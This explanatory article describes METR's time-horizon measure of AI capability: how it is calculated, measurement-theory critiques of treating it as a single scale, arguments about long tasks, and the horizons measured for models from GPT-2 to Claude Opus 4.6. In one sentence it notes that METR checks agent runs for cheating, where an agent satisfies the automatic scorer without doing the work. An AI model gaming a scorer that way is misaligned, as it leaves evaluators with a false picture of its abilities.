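# Human task-completion time as a scale for AI capability

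## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A time horizon measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by how long people take to do the same work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR plots time horizons against the systems' release dates, and the resulting chart rises exponentially and has become known far outside the field. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of the chart, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from US senator Bernie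 Sanders. METR was still using time horizons in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Because so much depends on the time horizon, it matters whether it ranks AI systems on a single valid scale and whether that scale also applies to people.

### Why measure in human time

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share completed. The score has no unit and depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, so 70% on a set of grammar questions cannot be meaningfully compared with 70% on a set of research problems.

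Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, described the cycle in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Scores on a new benchmark start low and rise as developers improve their systems, until they approach 100%, or whatever ceiling the errors in the test allow. The benchmark then no longer separates a good system from a better one. Comparing the systems of 2017 with those of 2025 therefore meant using an easy old test and a hard new one, and judging by impression how much harder the new one was. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, gives GPT-2, a text-completion model from 2019, and Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, as a pair too far apart for meaningful comparison on existing benchmarks.

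Even within one benchmark, the percentage score can be misleading. A footnote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of the paper, points to tests whose questions cluster at a few levels of difficulty. If half the questions are easy and half are very hard, a system that has mastered the easy half scores 50%. Its score may then stay at 50% for a long time while the system improves, and jump once it can answer the hard questions.

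Working time gives such different tests a common unit, because one can measure how long a person takes on either a grammar question or a programming project. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) had earlier proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures, and a one-month AGI would write large software applications. METR adopted the use of human time, but it records whether a system completes a task rather than whether it beats experts, and its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity instead of covering most cognitive tasks.

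METR linked a task's length to its difficulty for AI because agents (models with tools, left to work through a task by themselves) seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, as does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, yet the equation is in a clear sense harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave this kind of difficulty out, since AI models could already solve olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone but still stumbled over errands. He said that timing only people with the relevant expertise should bring the measure closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative and conceded that the separation is imperfect. For example, one of METR's long tasks, an attack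 on a modified version of an old cryptographic function, demands specialist knowledge more than a long series of steps. Human time is therefore a proxy for difficulty, and how good a proxy it is has to be tested against data.

### The three steps

Kwa and colleagues define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Calculating it takes three steps.

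METR first pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The tasks in the 2025 paper take people from one second to 30 hours. They include picking out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (8 hours). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs 20 minutes and another 80, the length is the square root of 20 × 80, or 40 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 50. According to Rein, METR uses the geometric mean because completion times spread out by ratios, so one very slow person would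 dominate an ordinary average. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the ordinary average about 25% higher. For tasks that nobody attempted or finished, METR uses an estimate.

The AI agent then attempts every task several times, because the same system can pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which holds the organisation's current figures, gives six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a graded score, such as how well a trained model performs, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For its eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also check the runs for cheating, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work.

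What remains is to fit a curve through the passes and fails. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, slightly simplified, the curve for one system is

logit p(t) = a − b·log₂(t)

where t is the human time of a task, here in minutes, and p(t) is the system's chance of success on tasks of that length. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is likelier and negative when failure is. The term log₂(t) counts doublings from one minute: 0 for one minute, 1 for two minutes, 2 for four. So a is the system's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length.

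The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even. Setting the logit to zero gives a = b·log₂(t), hence log₂(t) = a/b, and so

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

A computer finds a and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. According to a March note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), the fit runs separately for each AI system and gives less weight to tasks that are near-copies of one another. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen similar tasks together weigh as much as four unrelated ones.

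### A worked example

If a system has a horizon of 4 minutes, roughly Nguyen and Fithian's estimate for GPT-4, and b is 0.6, then a is 0.6 × log₂(4) = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. These values of a and b determine the rest of the curve.

| Human time of the task | log₂(t) | logit p(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | −2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 minute | 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 0 | 50% |
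| 16 minutes | 4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | −2.4 | 8% |

This system's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It fails almost one run in four on one-minute tasks and still completes one in twelve on tasks of about an hour. Doubling b to 1.2 while keeping the horizon at 4 minutes gives a much steeper curve, with 92% success at one minute and 8% at sixteen minutes. The two systems have the same 50% horizon but would be very different to work with, as their 80% horizons show. These are about 48 seconds for the shallow curve and 1 minute 48 seconds for the steep one.

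Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of the horizon h, as logit p = β(log h − log t). For a given slope β, p depends only on the ratio of h to t, so a system with a 4-minute horizon has the same chance on a 16-minute task as a system with a 4-hour horizon has on a 16-hour task. This is an assumption of the formula, and the data may or may not support it.

In item response theory, the standard method for exams, statisticians estimate the difficulty of each question from the record of who got it right. METR uses a similar curve but fixes the difficulty of each task in advance, using the time humans take to complete it, and estimates only the ability of the AI systems. This allows the result to be expressed in minutes and hours, and Nguyen and Fithian regard it as the key idea of the method. They also give the most careful definition. For a given population of tasks, p(t) is the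 system's average success rate over all tasks with human time t, and the horizon at a success rate q is the task length at which p(t) equals q. The definition works only if success falls steadily as tasks get longer. The horizon also depends on the population of tasks, so the same system can have a different horizon on a different population.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the calculation ignores how long the AI system takes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, as they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

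Models fail at some tasks much shorter than their horizons and succeed at some much longer ones, as the table above shows. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page by a research group that follows trends in AI, is therefore wrong to describe the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. METR warns against handing over all tasks shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The kind of task also matters. Epoch AI observed that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people kept writing them after the best systems had reached horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks.

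The 50% is an average over tasks as well as over runs. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A particular two-hour task may therefore well be one that the model always completes or one that it never does, and its length is not enough to tell which.

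A long task, in METR's sense, has parts that depend on one another. When a programmer debugs a complex system, for example, each repair may expose a fault she can understand only in light of what she has already tried. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. The same applies to searching an enormous text for a few facts.

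### Three claims that rest on the number

People use time horizons to support three claims of very unequal strength, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that horizons track progress on one kind of task. If METR holds its tasks and their human times fixed, and each new generation of systems completes longer ones, then AI is getting better at work of that sort. Some timing errors do little harm to this claim. If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. METR's January note, written by a main author of the original paper, defends the measure chiefly on this ground. He stands by the long-run rate of growth and attaches much less weight to the exact horizon of any one system.

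A stronger claim is that horizons rank AI systems in general, so that a system with a four-hour horizon is simply more capable than one with a two-hour horizon. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay, says METR hopes for an "omnibenchmark" for roughly any model on any task. Kwa and colleagues are more guarded in print, cautioning that a horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and context of the people timed. Many who share the chart are less careful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts by researchers, engineers and businesspeople who take it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The ranking claim holds only if systems rank in the same order on other kinds of work as on software tasks, and if tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI in that other work.

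A time horizon does not by itself put AI and humans on one scale, although Kwa and colleagues present it as a way to quantify AI capabilities in terms of human ones. The formula includes a success rate for the AI system but none for people, who enter only through the times of their successful attempts. A programmer who takes two hours over the tasks she finishes, and gives up on a third of them, contributes the same two hours as a colleague who finishes them all. A "two-hour" system is therefore not necessarily equal to a person with two hours to spend. Placing people on the scale would require knowing how often they succeed at tasks of each length and whether their success rate falls with length in a similar way. It would also require specifying which people are being compared and how well they already know the project.

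## Measurement theory: what a valid single scale would require

A scale can show that a four-hour system is better than a two-hour system without showing that it is twice as good. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful, and his three main types are still in use.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a step or a lap. An interval scale also gives distances. The rise from 20°C to 30°C equals the rise from 100°C to 110°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But multiples don't carry over from one unit to the other. 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes multiples meaningful. A four-hour film is twice as long as a two-hour film whether the length is measured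 in hours, minutes or seconds.

Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this classification to AI. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point (ax + b, with a positive), and a ratio scale allows only a change of unit. A claim such as "twice as much" is meaningful if it stays true under every change the scale allows.

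To measure distances on a scale, people need fixed reference points. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the freezing and boiling of water as familiar examples. Such points were hard to find. Drawing on a history of the thermometer, Daniel Filan said on AXRP that early proposals included the hottest day of summer, and that one old instrument has separate marks for mild and vehement boiling because the water's temperature differs between the two. The problem was also circular, because nobody could confirm that a reference point always had the same temperature without already having a thermometer.

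Minutes form a ratio scale, but capability expressed in minutes does not necessarily form one. Price is also a ratio scale, yet a £20 bottle of wine does not necessarily taste twice as good as a £10 bottle.

### Order without distances

In an August 2026 critique of AI measurement in general, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark data can usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much.

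His reasoning has two steps, from the score to what the test measures (answering these maths questions), and from that to what people care about (being good at maths). Order carries over through both steps if each link is loosely positive. If Ann gets six questions right out of ten and Ben gets four, Ann is probably better at maths. Distances carry over only if both links are close to laws of nature. Sprinting roughly meets this standard, since someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed also has a ratio scale in football, and it helps a footballer, but the greatest players do not run ten times faster than ordinary professionals.

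More elaborate statistics move the difficulty elsewhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, places AI models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for each benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With the usual logistic curve and α = 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Going from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% as two. Those distances come from the curve. Lewis expects that another reasonable curve would leave the broad trend intact. He has more trouble with the assumption that one shape fits every benchmark, from chess puzzles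 to science questions, and without it only the order is left.

Lewis argues that the exponential growth in time horizons may result from the choice of scale, even though horizons are measured in units of time. The share of METR's tasks that each model completes has risen roughly linearly, with a faster rise from 2024. Each increase of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results look roughly linear when plotted as the share of tasks completed and exponential when plotted as time horizons.

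To explain why, he borrows a form that psychologists use for how long people take over test items:

log₁₀(time) = difficulty − ability

Suppose that each further unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten, and that an AI system masters one more unit every two years. The human time for the hardest tasks it can do then grows tenfold every two years, even though the system progresses through the units of difficulty at a constant rate. On this reading, the exponential describes how much longer people take as tasks get harder.

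Lewis also considers what follows from taking the minutes literally. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months apart, have 50% horizons of 293 and 719 minutes on METR's tasks. The gain of 426 minutes exceeds the earlier model's entire horizon, so one version update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same step is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the total since GPT-2 if GPT-2's horizon was around two seconds. The uncertainty on both horizons is large, but any exponential trend will eventually produce the same oddity.

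This last argument appeals to intuition, and Lewis admits that the choice between minutes and doublings is partly a matter of taste. He also allows slightly more than a simple ordering, since people can often rank the gaps between things without measuring them. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though nobody has a unit for democracy.

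### What a defender of the exponential would have to show

The claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months is about minutes, and needs no theory of capability. Its defender has to show that the tasks stay fixed, that an exponential fits better than other curves, and that errors in the human times do not grow or shrink with task length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to stronger baseliners, a bias that would distort the trend.

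Lewis's argument does not undermine this narrow claim. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, shares his distrust of benchmark scores but counts METR's horizons among the exceptions with natural units, because they estimate a real quantity directly. Some forecasts are also unaffected by the argument. If the forecaster has the right curve, the date on which horizons reach a working month of 167 hours is the same whether the axis shows minutes or doublings.

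To defend the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially", one would need a second quantity that people already accept as what they mean by capability, that has its own ratio scale, and that rises in proportion to the horizon. Economic value is the obvious candidate, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but so far its link to the horizon looks loose. METR warns in its January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more labour. METR also reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of priced software jobs, a result the note's author cannot explain.

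Another option is to track something narrower than capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that recent models of AI speeding up its own development often track computational efficiency, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence but does not model intelligence.

Even good units may not settle whether progress is linear or exponential. In chess, a 400-point lead in Elo rating means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who calls progress linear or exponential has to name the quantity. Lewis has not shown that equal doublings of task time are equal steps in ability, nor has METR shown this for equal increases in minutes.

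### Attaching ability to an outside unit

Nguyen and Fithian give the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent for expressing an ability in the units of something else. A reading test by itself yields a score without a unit. Lexile rates the difficulty of a text from its sentence length and the rarity of its words, then rates a reader by the level of text they should understand with about 75% comprehension. A teacher can then match a pupil to a book. METR's method has the same design, but it rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human and uses a 50% success rate as the threshold.

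Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring and break it into three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI system from the record of passes and fails alone.
2. Find the curve that links each task's outside label, here its human time, to its estimated difficulty.
3. For each system, find the difficulty at which it has an even chance, and read off the human time that goes with it.

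METR's fit does the first two steps at once by assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The Epoch index does only the first step, so it can combine many benchmarks that lack human completion times, but its numbers have no meaning outside the index.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the anchored number is valid if five questions have favourable answers. They assume the answers to the first three and test the other two.

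The tasks must be representative, so that solving them shows a system is capable in the intended sense. METR acknowledged a possible selection effect in its January note, because its staff mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

The method gives each task one difficulty and each system one ability. For a single scale to be valid, these numbers must predict nearly everything about which systems pass which tasks. If some systems are better at one kind of task and others at another, one ability number per system can't represent that difference.

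On a valid single scale, "two hours" should mean the same thing on every task, and the times must be measured well. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the reference population, the people whose completion times are used.

A valid scale requires human completion time to predict how difficult a task is for AI. Suppose system A completes 50% of 4-minute tasks and 47% of 15-minute tasks, while system B completes 53% and 50%. B's 50% horizon (15 minutes) is nearly four times A's (4 minutes), but B's success rate is only three percentage points higher at each length. Human time hardly predicts success in that range, so the large difference in horizons reflects only a small difference in performance. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this requirement failed on tests of video understanding, where video length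 was too weakly related to difficulty to give any horizon.

An increase from 3 to 30 minutes takes up the same height on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. The two increases represent the same gain in ability only if difficulty rises by the same amount over both. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks overall, but hardly at all among tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes.

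The last of these questions is Lewis's, put in a form that data can partly answer. If estimated difficulty rose in a straight line with log time, each doubling of human completion time would add the same amount of difficulty for the systems. This would not be evidence about difficulty outside the task suite.

### When the order flips

If capability does not lie on a single dimension, even the ranking of systems can depend on how different kinds of work are weighted. In a hypothetical example, system A has a horizon of 240 minutes on software and 10 minutes on visual tasks, while system B has horizons of 120 and 40 minutes. Each system's overall score is the weighted geometric mean of its two horizons. With equal weights, B ranks higher, at 69 minutes to A's 49. With three quarters of the weight on software, A ranks higher, at 108 minutes to B's 91.

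| System | Software | Visual tasks | Average, equal weights | Average, three quarters software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 min | 10 min | 49 min | 108 min |
| B | 120 min | 40 min | 69 min | 91 min |

A is one doubling ahead of B on software and two doublings behind on visual tasks, so B leads with equal weights and A leads only when software has more than two thirds of the weight. Someone has to choose the weights before either can be called more capable. Better timing, more runs or a larger task suite would not remove that choice, because the order would depend on the weights even if every number in the table were exact. If A were ahead on both kinds of work, it would rank first whatever the weights.

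Such flips happen within a single subject. Lizka cites the results of two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems grouped into tiers by difficulty. In December 2025 one model solved roughly 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%, so which is better at mathematics depends on the tier. Flips need not be common, though. Lewis himself notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests rise together, and that this is why a single index works as well as it does.

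### Why longer tasks should be harder

A correlation between human time and AI failure is more trustworthy if there is a reason for it. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. If any error causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.5%, it will finish a 138-step task equally often. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task within reach, so small gains in reliability produce large gains in horizon. Longer tasks also magnify differences between agents. An agent with 98% reliability per step is hard to distinguish from the 99% agent on a single step, but it completes only a quarter of 69-step tasks. David Rein mentioned on AXRP the related idea of a constant failure rate per unit of human time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, which weakens the effect.

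Longer tasks are also likely to require more skills. A one-minute task may require knowing only one command, whereas a day-long task may require using a database, applying a statistical method and judging what the client wants. A system that lacks any one of these skills will fail even if it makes no other mistakes. Repeated runs of the same task should distinguish this kind of failure from random slips, because a missing skill makes every run fail, while random slips make only some runs fail.

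Longer tasks also require keeping more context in mind. For example, Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a programmer has to remember the exact state of the code while debugging, which is METR's example of work whose parts depend on one another.

Training may also matter. Complete records of month-long projects, including false starts, are presumably much rarer than short worked examples, and each practice attempt at a long task uses more resources. This explanation is plausible but not established.

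None of these reasons always holds, as Rein illustrated on AXRP with an example from the 1940s. Organisations then paid people to do arithmetic, and multiplying ten-digit numbers was slow, expensive work. Ranking tasks by human labour would have put it far beyond machines, but machines soon did it very well. An electronic calculator rarely makes mistakes, needs only one skill and has little to remember, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard a calculation is for the machine from how long it takes a person. The same could gradually happen to tasks that now take people hours. Nguyen and Fithian accordingly see no prior reason why tasks longer than those in METR's suite should continue the pattern of the shorter ones.

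### When long projects come apart

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a specific reason in March 2026 for expecting the pattern to break. She starts from how easily people can divide up work. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several programmers. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they are hard to separate because, for example, the game's logic depends on how the graphics work. A month-long project is easier to divide. For an online shop, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list, and a written plan helps. People nearly always split up projects that take years of labour.

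Many very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones, like the thousand mathematics problems that METR declines to count as one long task. Cotra allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. But in the extreme case where every very long task could be split up, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Beyond 80 hours, extra length would then add cost but hardly any difficulty.

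She points out that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. The results were imperfect, and these jobs were unusually well specified. Exact specification may explain the success just as well as divisibility does, and the two are hard to separate because precise specification makes work easy to divide.

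A METR staff member proposed a different measure of difficulty, the calendar time a large team would need. For example, a 1,000-hour project might consist of 50 hours of planning, twenty separate 45-hour pieces, and 50 hours of fitting them together. One person would need 1,000 hours, but a team of twenty would need about 145. A proof that takes a mathematician 1,000 hours of connected thought might take a team nearly as long. The two tasks would then differ in difficulty by almost a factor of seven when measured by team time, even though they take one person equally long.

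On METR's existing tasks, which run from seconds to about 20 hours, Cotra says solo time and team time have been very similar, so we cannot yet tell from the data which is the better guide to difficulty. The two would diverge on longer work. If team time is the better guide, horizons in solo time should begin to grow faster than exponentially even when AI systems improve at an unchanged pace. The steeper curve would then reflect the makeup of long projects, which is the comparability problem at the long end of the scale. But team time depends on how well the team is organised, and it would cost far more to measure than one person's working day.

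Cotra doubts that decomposition will fully work. Even on projects with careful records, people benefit from a shared understanding of the whole project that the task list doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people without this understanding could carry out might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more documentation than human teams do, and she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a large class of software.

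METR's January note finds the unit unclear for tasks that take months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained and include no repeated human interaction, while most human work lasting months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The note concludes that there is no right answer about which meaning to use.

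## Measured horizons on software tasks

METR has measured time horizons on three collections of tasks, which it introduced in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. All three consist largely of software work. People often quote figures from different collections side by side, which can mislead because a model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it.

### The first suite

The 170 tasks of the March 2025 suite came from three sources. METR took 97 from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), its own collection of tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The shortest tasks include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A task of about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could be paid jobs on their own take around an hour.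 An eight-hour task, such as speeding up the trading program, is a valuable project.

Another seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine learning research problems, each of which METR rates at eight hours. The remaining 66 were new single-step tasks, which METR called Software Atomic Actions. Each takes a developer between one and 30 seconds. One example is picking the shell script out of four files.

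METR needed the very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, because those models could complete few of the longer ones. The oldest part of the chart therefore depends on questions quite unlike the agent tasks used for the newer part, and success rates drop abruptly at the boundary between the two sets. As a check, METR left out the short tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, close enough for Kwa and colleagues to conclude that the two trends agree.

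METR tested twelve leading models and four slightly weaker ones. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated this interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of task families, tasks within them and runs on each task, and taking the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

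Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 of these runs, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder. The drop in repeated mistakes is what one would expect if horizons grow partly because agents learn to recover from errors.

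METR then applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects. Horizons also rose exponentially there, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Some of the gap may come from the way annotators estimated the human times. Even so, a doubling time for AI on software needs to be reported with the task suite used to measure it.

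### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025 a forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the year's headline results were based on few tasks. The best horizons of 2025 were mostly between one and four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

Its main example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the chart first appeared. The model passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR's fit gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it had passed none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. There were only six of these longer tasks, most of them security contests that require breaking into a system. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been avoiding training on hacking at the time, for safety reasons. If so, the 59 minutes partly reflected a training policy. Bad luck could also have lowered the estimate,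 since a model able to do 30% of all such tasks would fail every one of a random six about 12% of the time.

The author also argues that developers could train their models for the benchmark. HCAST's public documentation describes the topic of each task, and most of the tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are hacking contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy or generate practice material on exactly those topics, and because the range contains 14 tasks, one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. The author does not accuse any company of training for this purpose, but worries that METR measures skills developers already concentrate on for commercial reasons.

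METR's staff responded to criticism of the sample size by pointing to the long-term trend. A twofold error in one model's horizon would barely change that trend over six years. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is almost twelve doublings. If o3's true horizon were half the reported figure, there would be almost eleven doublings, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer.

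Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the reported horizon rose from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 2.3 doublings, or about one every four months. Over a period this short, a twofold error in the later figure could account for the whole acceleration, since halving that figure gives a doubling time of seven months, the old rate. An error that large in one model's horizon alone is less likely than it sounds, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. Estimates that use more models also show faster growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. But his figure for 2025 depends on the same few tasks.

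The long trend does not rule out bias from training. If developers trained their models more each year on security contests and machine-learning exercises, horizons would grow faster on METR's suite than on other software work, and the slope itself would be biased. In the discussion under the post, METR staff and readers showed that fitting other curves gives much the same trend, and the post's author came to see the overlap between METR's topics and the developers' priorities as the bigger risk. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper disputed some of the post's claims but agreed that the number and choice of tasks were among the measure's main weaknesses.

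A smaller result in the post fits Lewis's comparison of raw scores with horizons. The post recovers the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, assuming the same slope for every model. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, attributed this partly to the suite's task lengths, which are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, METR was running out of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, which was too short for upcoming models. In January 2026, METR released a replacement, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR kept the same method but added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

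The change produced different estimates for the same models. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5 minutes to 4, and the one for its November 2023 version fell from 9 minutes to 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, at 4 hours 53 minutes in METR's later figures.

The second suite's lower figures for old models make the trend steeper. In the roughly two years between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled five times on the first suite, or once every five months, and a little over six times on the second, or once every four months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post on the second suite, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), against threefold before 2024 (7.6 months). Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks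 and learns from its scores, took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and could no longer expand so fast.

Some horizon estimates changed because of the analysis alone, without any new runs. In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes. Early in March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. That drop is about a quarter of a doubling on METR's logarithmic chart, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

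### Near the top of the suite

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and the table applies that rule of thumb to the models up to GPT-5. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's report on GPT-5, as cited by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The o3 figure is 18 minutes lower than in the original paper.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
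|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | about half to double | first |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | about half to double | first |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | about half to double | first |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | about half to double | first |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | first |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 1.1 |

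The last two intervals are much wider than the others, and lopsided. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is a little under half the estimate and the upper limit is five and a half times the estimate.

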